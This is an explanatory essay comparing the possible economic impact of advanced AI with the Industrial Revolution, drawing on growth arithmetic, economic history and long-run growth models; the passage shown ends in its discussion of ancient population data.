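# Would advanced AI be a bigger transition than the Industrial Revolution, and would it be humanity's last invention?

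## The two claims and what would make a transition bigger

Economists, philosophers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often make two claims about its future. One is that AI could change the world more than the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in Britain around 1760 and has since spread to most of the world. The other is that AI would be humanity's last invention, because once machines surpass people at all intellectual work, including inventing, people would no longer need to invent anything. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s. It concerns who does the inventing, regardless of what happens to the size of the economy.

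The comparison with the Industrial Revolution gained its most prominent supporters on 13 July 2026, when a group of economists and AI researchers released a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". They write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it complements people.

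The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 people had signed when it was published, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later there were close to 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Some signatories have a commercial stake in the subject. They include executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, where he heads its economic studies of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, *UVA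 Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026).

Every claim the statement makes about the future is qualified by "may" or "could", so someone who gives a transformation of that size a one-in-ten chance can sign it as honestly as someone who thinks it nearly certain. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, signed it, though he has published one of the lower estimates of AI's effect on output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, compare his estimate with their own most cautious scenario, in which AI leaves GDP in 2030 just 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. Acemoglu's figure is slightly lower. He signed because he wants to redirect AI away from replacing people.

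John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked the statement's one unconditional verb, "must". He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. But he grants that AI might have big effects. So the signatures are good evidence that many economists take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is. Measuring that requires surveys that ask economists for numbers.

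### What counts as transformative

The statement doesn't define "larger". The closest thing to a standard measure is a definition from ten years earlier. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based on effects, so a system that lacks many human abilities still qualifies if it changes the world enough, whether or not the change is for the better.

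Because this leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI would count if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. It would also count if it could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016, or if an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons became the main driver of the transition. The jobs test only requires ability, so a system that could do most of the world's work but nobody deployed would pass the detailed definition and fail the short one. He concedes that neither version strictly implies the other.

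Many readers took him to mean something much smaller. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser explained in a later note for Open Philanthropy that people tended to think of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to far more modest changes. To show the size of the change intended, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. The rise that followed the first Industrial Revolution is much larger than anything else on the charts, including the effects of the Black Death, the world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

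A footnote in the same note distinguishes between when a change becomes more or less inevitable and when people feel it. By 1810, the Industrial Revolution's eventual effects on the world may have been almost guaranteed, though most had yet to occur. If AI follows that pattern, the decisive developments could come decades before their effects appear in any statistics. The claim is therefore hard to confirm or refute with current data.

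Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the word "transformative" too loose and split it into levels. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most of life, and its precedents are general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions. Radically transformative AI would also cause extreme changes in measures of human progress, and the only precedents they find are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Removing electricity now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people, but electricity alone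 did not change those measures as the Industrial Revolution did. What Karnofsky calls transformative is therefore what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative, and consultancies may well use the word to mean something else.

Economists tend to prefer a numerical threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets it at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average, according to the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, which RAND calls the "residual". If the historical average is around 1% a year, a round figure for rich countries, the threshold would be roughly 3 to 5%. That would be extraordinary by modern standards but still far below the rates that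 other writers discuss. The verbal comparison has also changed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) described change "comparable to the Industrial Revolution but with far greater speed and scope", while the July statement, seven months later, used the word "larger".

### The arithmetic of growth

Arguments about the size of a transition soon become arguments about growth rates, whose compounding effects are hard to picture. The usual measure is gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. If it grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, written as a fraction, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, this is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

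| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

An economy growing at 30% a year grows twelve times as fast as one growing at 2.5%, but if they start at the same size, it will be nearly 400 times as large after 25 years. Differences near the top of the table take longer to show. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2% a year and stayed there, GDP per head would be 7% higher after a decade. That gain would be substantial but hardly unprecedented, since the United States had a productivity boom between 1995 and 2004.

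Growth of 30% a year has become the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this precisely as gross world product exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes rapid recovery from a disaster.

An economy that grows at 30% every year is still growing exponentially, because the rate stays the same. Growth is hyperbolic when the rate rises as the economy gets larger. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as d*Y*/d*t* ∼ *Y*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *Y* is output and *c* is greater than one. When *c* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, the one after that takes 5, and output becomes infinite after 40 years. No real economy can do that, so the equation can describe an acceleration for a while but must break down before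 that date.

### Five senses of "bigger"

"Bigger" can mean higher peak growth, a larger total change in living conditions, greater speed, wider reach or more permanence. People who argue about AI and the Industrial Revolution often use the word in different senses.

Economists pay the most attention to peak growth because their models produce it directly, but it can be a poor guide to other measures of a transition, such as the accumulated change. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, but GDP that year is only 32% above the path without AI. An ordinary economy grows by about that much in a decade or so.

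Total change is how different life is at the end of a transition from what it was at the start, and money is only part of that. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or the quality of social life, so even this broad comparison has gaps. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz on what current GDP figures miss, such as free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. AI might therefore change daily life more than the growth figures show.

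Speed is how long the transition takes, from its first effects to its last. Muehlhauser uses the dates 1760 to 1830, roughly, for the British Industrial Revolution, and the large gains in welfare took many decades more. Korinek argues for urgency in the press release because societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Size and speed multiply here, since ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year.

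A transition's reach depends on how many people it affects and how many parts of their lives it changes. Nuclear weapons profoundly changed relations between great powers but had little effect on most of ordinary economic life. The Industrial Revolution eventually changed nearly every part of life for nearly everyone, though very unevenly. Life expectancy rose first in the countries that industrialised early, and Muehlhauser notes that it began rising later in China and India.

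As for permanence, the Black Death killed a huge number of people, but as far as Muehlhauser could tell, life expectancy soon recovered to roughly its old level. Booms can fade too. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out that some innovations raise productivity growth as adoption spreads, but the effect fades once the market is saturated. General-purpose technologies and inventions that improve the method of invention have long-lasting effects on growth.

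A transition can be bigger than the Industrial Revolution in one of these senses and smaller in another. Suppose AI raises world growth to 30% a year for five years, and growth then returns to its old rate. The world economy would be 3.7 times as large at the end of the boom as at the start. No recorded transition matches that for peak growth or speed. But 150 years of growth at only 2% a year multiply an economy more than 19-fold, and the AI boom would have to last over eleven years to do the same. People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about which transition was bigger, because they could be using different measures.

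### Three questions inside every forecast

Any forecast of effects on this scale depends on what AI will be able to do, how fast people will adopt it, and what its use will change. Korinek and colleagues build their model along these lines, with separate inputs for the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how large the gain is on each.

As a rough approximation, the answers multiply. Say AI could help with half of all work, firms use it for a fifth of that half, and it cuts costs by 30% where they use it. The saving is then 3% of total costs. If firms used it everywhere it could help, the saving would be 15%, even with no change in the technology. In the July statement, "may" applies to the question about ability, and a single "could" covers both use and effects.

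One common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. If AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, the result could be an intelligence explosion. In that case, past trends in ability would be a poor guide to future progress.

Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology from its first working version to ordinary use. It depends on costs, habits, regulation and the reorganisation of firms, none of which automatically changes faster when AI models improve.

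How much AI changes depends heavily on which tasks it doesn't speed up. If a project consists of six months of design and six months of testing, and AI makes design instantaneous, the project still takes six months. Testing has become the bottleneck, the task that limits the speed of the whole project. Agrawal and colleagues, drawing on work by the economist Ben Jones, list physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption as bottlenecks to innovation. How much a bottleneck limits the whole depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is below one, each task is essential, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 but report that published estimates fall on both sides of one, so economists who expect exactly the same technology could still disagree considerably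 about its effects.

Much of the research assumes that AI will gain the necessary abilities. When Brynjolfsson opened a conference on transformative AI in September 2025, he asked the economists to assume that the technology exists and work out what follows in their own fields. Such exercises produce conditional forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Davidson's 2021 study tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. A reader who thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and who sees no other route to explosive growth, would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 15%.

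## How large the Industrial Revolution was

The measured effect of the Industrial Revolution is very different for Britain and for the world. Income per head in Britain roughly doubled between 1760 and 1860, a change that now takes 35 years in a country where it grows at 2% a year. The economist Brad DeLong estimates that world income per head rose more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. Life expectancy more than doubled over the same period.

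### How fast Britain grew

Until the 1980s, many economic historians relied on estimates of national income that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then revised growth sharply downwards. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, sets the old and new rates for income per head side by side:

| Period | Deane and Cole, % a year | Crafts, % a year |
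|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The older growth rates imply that income per head nearly doubled from 1760 to 1830, while Crafts's imply that it rose by only a quarter. According to Econlib, he estimated income per head, in 1970 dollars, at about $400 in 1760, $430 in 1800, $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860.

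Both camps worked largely from the same raw data. Nobody measured national income at the time, so historians reconstruct it from the output of separate industries. The total depends on how much weight each industry gets, because the industries grew at very different rates. Between 1760 and 1800, cotton output grew by 7.6% a year and iron by 4.1%, but linen by only 1.4% and leather by 0.6%. Giving cotton too much weight therefore makes industry as a whole seem to have grown faster than it did.

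Harley thought that earlier writers had made this kind of mistake. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* built new indices of industrial production and found growth about a third slower than the existing estimates. This also nearly doubled the estimate of industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century, because slower growth to the same end point implies higher output at the start. Historians' estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole, as a British Academy lecture, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, points out.

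Javier Cuenca argued that cotton output must have grown faster than Crafts and Harley's low estimates imply, because cotton prices fell rapidly after 1770. His figures raise the growth of total output between 1760 and 1801 from 1% to about 1.4% a year. Because population grew by about 40% over the same years, output per head rises by about 25% on Cuenca's figures, compared with about 6% on Crafts's. Crafts and Harley replied that his prices imply a far larger cotton industry in 1770 than anyone had assumed. Peter Temin also objected to the low estimates, because Britain kept exporting linen, glass, pottery, buttons and soap, which suggests that these industries were improving too.

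Later work changed the estimates only a little. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts accepted that output per industrial worker had grown faster than researchers in the 1980s thought, though still more slowly than earlier writers claimed. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues then produced annual GDP estimates going back to the thirteenth century. Using these, Crafts found in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that output per worker grew by 0.43% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% from 1830 to 1860. His last survey of the subject, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), describes a gradual acceleration with no "take-off".

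Mokyr explains, mostly with arithmetic, how growth this slow can still count as a revolution. A fast-growing sector adds little to overall growth while it is small. Suppose a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows at a constant 4% a year, while everything else grows at 1%. The whole economy grows at only 1.3% at first. After 30 years the modern sector produces 21% of output. It takes 74 years to reach half, and by then the whole economy is growing at 2.5%.

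That sector changed dramatically. According to Gregory Clark's teaching chapter *The Industrial Revolution*, turning raw cotton into a pound of yarn cost about a week of an unskilled labourer's wages in 1784 and less than three hours' wages in 1832. Britain used 2.6 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760 and 621 million in 1850. Mokyr quotes the merchant Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1814 that the rapidity of progress in manufactures "exceeds all credibility", although on Crafts's figures income per head was then growing by only about half a percent a year.

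### Productivity from wages and population

A newer estimate avoids adding up industries altogether. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, work from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. In an economy with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker has less land to work with, so wages fall as population rises. In its simplest form, their equation is

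*w* = φ − α*l* + *a*

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *l* of the number of workers and *a* of productivity, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. Plague cut England's population by half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. By 1630 both were almost exactly back where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together, so productivity must have been rising.

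One way to estimate α is to compare wages and population before and after the Black Death. Productivity is then the remainder in the equation. It grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860, or roughly 0.2% and 0.5% a year. Output could grow faster than productivity because production came to depend less on land, so population growth lowered output per worker by less than before. Bouscasse and colleagues treat this change as a separate cause of growth. If they left it out, they would find a much larger jump in productivity around 1810.

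The estimates are sensitive to such choices, and they changed between drafts. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) put productivity growth at 4% a decade up to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another draft's abstract put it at 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. In all the versions, productivity grew before the Industrial Revolution and grew faster during it, but they differ in how sharp the change was.

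### Steam arrived late

Bouscasse and colleagues link the falling importance of land to the spread of steam power, since people no longer needed land to produce energy. But steam power was still scarce for most of the British Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and as late as 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied about 160,000 horsepower, no more than its waterwheels.

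Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, worked out how much this added to growth in output per worker. He counted two effects. One was the increase in steam engines and railways per worker, weighted by the share of national income that their owners earned. The other was the saving as steam power and rail transport became cheaper. The published version of his estimates gives these contributions:

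| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam engines took decades to become cheap to run. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, largely because engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure. Steam's largest contribution to growth therefore came about a century after Watt's patent, and more than half of it came from railways. That contribution was smaller than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

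Crafts's method leaves out spillovers, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities once power was cheap, or from steamships opening up trade. Earlier research found these negligible before 1850, and Crafts thinks they may have been much larger afterwards. Including them would increase steam's total effect but place even more of it late in the period. Any comparison between AI and the steam engine therefore needs to specify a date, because steam's effect on productivity before 1830 would be extremely easy to exceed.

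### Engels' pause

Growth in output is a poor measure of how ordinary people were doing. Friedrich Engels, writing about England in 1844, accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Robert Allen thought Engels was largely right. Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the following sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

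In Allen's model, the new technology raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested part of their profits. Once they had built up enough capital for the new technology, wages began to rise in line with productivity. On this account, growing inequality was part of how the economy grew, and inequality would have increased even without the bad harvests and wars that other historians blame.

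Crafts disputes this. Using what he takes to be Allen's method, he gets a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%. He also objects to measuring workers' share of national income with wages adjusted for the cost of living. The share depends on wages relative to the prices of what Britain produced, and some of those prices, such as the price of cotton cloth, were falling fast. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27% relative to the cost of living but by 40% relative to the prices of British output, while output per worker rose by 44%. On these figures, labour's share barely changed, from 61% to 59%. The share going to profits rose, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

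Bouscasse and colleagues favour another explanation for the slow rise in wages, which is population growth. It rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year in the following half-century. According to the models that Crafts cites, the earlier economy could have supported population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling, and the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead, wages rose by about 12% by 1820. The rise in wages therefore understates the effect of the Industrial Revolution, which also prevented a fall.

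In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen still describes the average real wage as flat between 1770 and 1840, with wage inequality rising. Other wage series show more growth. Clark's rises by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf rises by 35%, but even Clark's increase is only about 0.6% a year. Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong found that a wider measure of British welfare rose by 39% between 1800 and 1850, compared with 32% for GDP per head, according to AIER's summary of their research. They also found stagnation in the late eighteenth century.

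Machines also ruined some workers, which is hard to see in averages. Handloom weavers gained at first, because mechanised spinning made yarn plentiful, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Crafts still thinks it is a mistake to use the period as a precedent for labour-saving AI, because technology improved too slowly then to resemble what people now fear.

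### The world since 1800

Most of the changes that make the Industrial Revolution look enormous happened after 1860, and many of them outside Britain. The worldwide figures below come mainly from data Muehlhauser collected in 2017 to compare life before and after industrialisation. The population figures are rounded.

| Measure | Level before | Level after | Decades taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British income per head, 1970 dollars | $400 in 1760 | $800 in 1860 | 10 |
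| British steam, water and wind power | 170,000 horsepower in 1800 | 9.8 million horsepower in 1907 | about 11 |
| World income per head, 1990 international dollars | $90–200 up to 1800 | $6,539 in 2000 | 20 |
| World life expectancy at birth | 25–30 years before 1800 | about 66 years in 2000 | 20 |
| People in extreme poverty | nearly everyone in 1800 | under 10% of the world today | about 20 |
| World population | about 1 billion in 1800 | about 6 billion in 2000 | 20 |

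Muehlhauser used the historian Ian Morris's estimates of energy use and war-making capacity. Energy use per person rose slowly over thousands of years and then sharply just after 1800. Less than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800.

Muehlhauser was struck that all the measures bend sharply upwards at about the same time, shortly after 1800. World life expectancy may have varied by about five years in all the centuries before industrialisation, and it has since risen by about 36. He summed up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened" in a companion post, which *Freedom and prosperity* (2019) quotes.

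It is unclear how much of this change the Industrial Revolution caused. Muehlhauser does not estimate a share. He assumes for convenience that it was the primary cause, and says this assumption is "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. The timing gives some reason for doubt. On DeLong's figures, world income per head was $300 in 1850 and $679 in 1900, and over 90% of the increase in dollars came in the twentieth century. By then there were many newer inventions, along with modern medicine and public health. Crediting the Industrial Revolution with all of this means counting everything that industrial society later discovered as part of it.

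### How uncertain the early figures are

The flat lines before 1800 depend heavily on assumptions. For life expectancy, Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line to represent what historians seem to believe, and he did much the same for extreme poverty. His democracy series is zero before 1800 because its dataset starts in that year. Morris's figures for energy and war-making cover only the most developed parts of the West and East, so they aren't world averages. According to the blog Cold Takes, most data on the quality of life go back to about 1700 at best.

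Poverty figures are also controversial. The anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that people in the past didn't need money to live well. HumanProgress replies that the lives of ordinary western Europeans before industrialisation were dismal. Hickel also prefers a poverty line of at least $7.40 a day, which would count many more people today as poor and make the fall in poverty look smaller.

Historians disagree even about England, which has unusually good records. Clark's productivity series implies that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Errors of this kind matter less to the global picture. If DeLong's world income figure for 1800 were too low by a factor of three, income per head would still have risen more than tenfold. The early data support the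 claim that the change was huge, but they can't settle whether it was tenfold or thirtyfold.

### The bar for AI

Each of these rises is a possible threshold for calling AI a bigger transition. The table shows the steady yearly growth needed to match each one over the original period, over 20 years and over 10 years.

| Rise to match | Size | Original pace | Over 20 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
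| British income per head, 1760–1860 | 2-fold | 0.7% for 100 years | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| World income per head, cautious figure | 10-fold | 1.2% for 200 years | 12% | 26% |
| World income per head, DeLong's figures | 33-fold | 1.8% for 200 years | 19% | 42% |
| Gross world product, DeLong's income figures and population growth | about 200-fold | 2.7% for 200 years | 30% | 70% |

The last row is larger because there were about six times as many people in 2000 as in 1800, and their average income was about 33 times as high. Matching the rise in the last row within 20 years would take growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

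On the British definition, rich countries could match the Industrial Revolution with hardly any help from AI. If their income per head keeps growing at 2% a year, as it has for a long time, it will double by the early 2060s. The threshold is even lower if measured by what British workers could buy, which rose by about 12% in the first fifty years.

A fairer comparison with Britain is based on how much growth sped up. On Crafts's figures, income per head grew 0.3% a year before 1760 and nearly 2% a year after 1830, between six and seven times as fast. Multiplying today's 2% growth rate by the same factor would give about 13% a year, while adding the same increase of 1.7 percentage points would give 3.7%. The British record gives no basis for choosing between these two methods.

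A third way to measure the Industrial Revolution is by productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity grew about two and a half times as fast after 1810 as in the two centuries before 1800. Britain's Industrial Revolution would therefore fall just short of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for "transformative", which is growth of at least three to five times the historical average.

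The worldwide definition is much more demanding, and parts of it may be impossible to match. Extreme poverty has fallen from nearly everyone to under a tenth of the world, and a fall that large can't happen again. Life expectancy could in principle rise by another 36 years, but Muehlhauser notes that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.8 years in the United States. AI would need to treat ageing itself or most other causes of death. Income has no such ceiling, but it would have to rise tenfold. An AI boom that doubled world income per head in ten years would match the income gain from Britain's century of industrialisation, and income would then still have to rise another fivefold.

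## What the long record of economic growth suggests

World income has never risen tenfold within a few decades, but growth has sped up enormously before. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If this acceleration is a lasting feature of human economies, growth of 30% a year would continue an old pattern, and AI might simply be what produces it. How plausible that is depends on what caused the acceleration and how reliable the figures for the ancient world are.

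### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation, from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines two older ideas. The first is that technology improves faster in a larger population, if everyone is equally likely to invent something and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology increases the population but leaves each person about as poor as before. Together they form a loop in which more people produce better technology, which supports more people. The population's growth rate should then be proportional to its size.

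This roughly matches the estimates Kremer used, in which the population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, 425 million in 1500 and 3 billion in 1960, while its growth rate rose from less than 0.01% a year to about 2%. For each extra billion people, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher.

Population and technology could both have risen for some other reason, so Kremer looked for another test. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them.

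| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and fire-making. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out. The chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 24. But the regions differed in much besides size, and the simple model gets population densities wrong. When Kremer sets it to match Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the estimate.

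### The equation and its infinity

Kremer's rule is a special case of the equation for hyperbolic growth:

(1/*Y*) d*Y*/d*t* = *sY*<sup>*B*</sup>

The left side is the growth rate of output *Y*, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(*B* × *g*) years, where *g* is the starting growth rate. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to output, *B* is 1, and an economy that starts at 2% a year has infinite output after 50 years.

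| Years from the start | Output, starting from 1 | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 50 | 100% |

Halfway to infinity, the economy has only doubled, and its growth rate would still look ordinary.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such an equation to 2,000 years of population estimates. It predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have picked partly as a joke. For a while the equation did better than many professional forecasts, but the actual population began to fall below its predictions around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The population was about 8 billion when the date passed.

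The equation has to fail before the date when it predicts infinite output. Roodman notes that it leaves out the time new technology takes to spread, the way people change their behaviour as circumstances change, and the natural resources that production uses up. When he added a resource that economic activity depletes, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. An economy can therefore accelerate for a long time without approaching infinite output, so the impossible end point is no reason to dismiss acceleration altogether. But we can't use the equation to predict how fast growth will be when the equation fails. Von Foerster's equation failed soon after population growth peaked at only 2.1% a year.

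### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth may have jumped between a few steady rates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with a series of "modes", each with a fixed doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows faster than the rest and eventually dominates.

He combined the modes in two ways. The first is a simple sum, in which old and new modes grow independently. In the second, which he prefers, they can compete with or support each other, which allows some transitions to be more gradual than others.

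| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, extrapolated | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

In the preferred version, farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before it. If the next mode makes a similar jump, the world economy will double roughly every two weeks. The estimated range is narrow, but it comes from only three earlier jumps, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The simple sum fits the data almost as well and allows a doubling time of four years, or growth of about 19% a year.

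Hanson also tested what his models would have predicted in 1900. The simple sum gives a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his data, while the preferred version gives only 22-fold. The preferred version has also predicted growth poorly since. It implies that the economy is gradually moving towards doubling every 6.3 years, but the doubling time was about 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the next doubling took 19. In the more cautious final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

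### Roodman's projection

David Roodman returned to smooth acceleration but added chance. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical version of his work, he fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to gross world product since 10,000 BC. In the model, a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects every later one, and the result is a range of possible histories. He estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

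In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the equation is right, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, but Roodman's own tests give reasons to doubt the equation. When he predicted each date using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the equation predicts. Since 1990, output has been well below the predicted level.

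The recent shortfall in growth makes 2047 a poor forecast even for someone who accepts Roodman's equation. His model starts from the size of the economy and does not use its current growth rate. Without the random shocks, an economy with a *B* of 0.55 can reach infinity in 28 years only if it is already growing at about 6.5% a year. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was about 3.7% a year, and starting from that rate, the same equation reaches infinity around 2070.

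### Are the ancient figures good enough?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found "very little empirical support" for the idea that growth accelerated smoothly over thousands of years. His main complaint is that the ancient data are mostly guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one source. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled historical population figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer and Roodman both use their figures.

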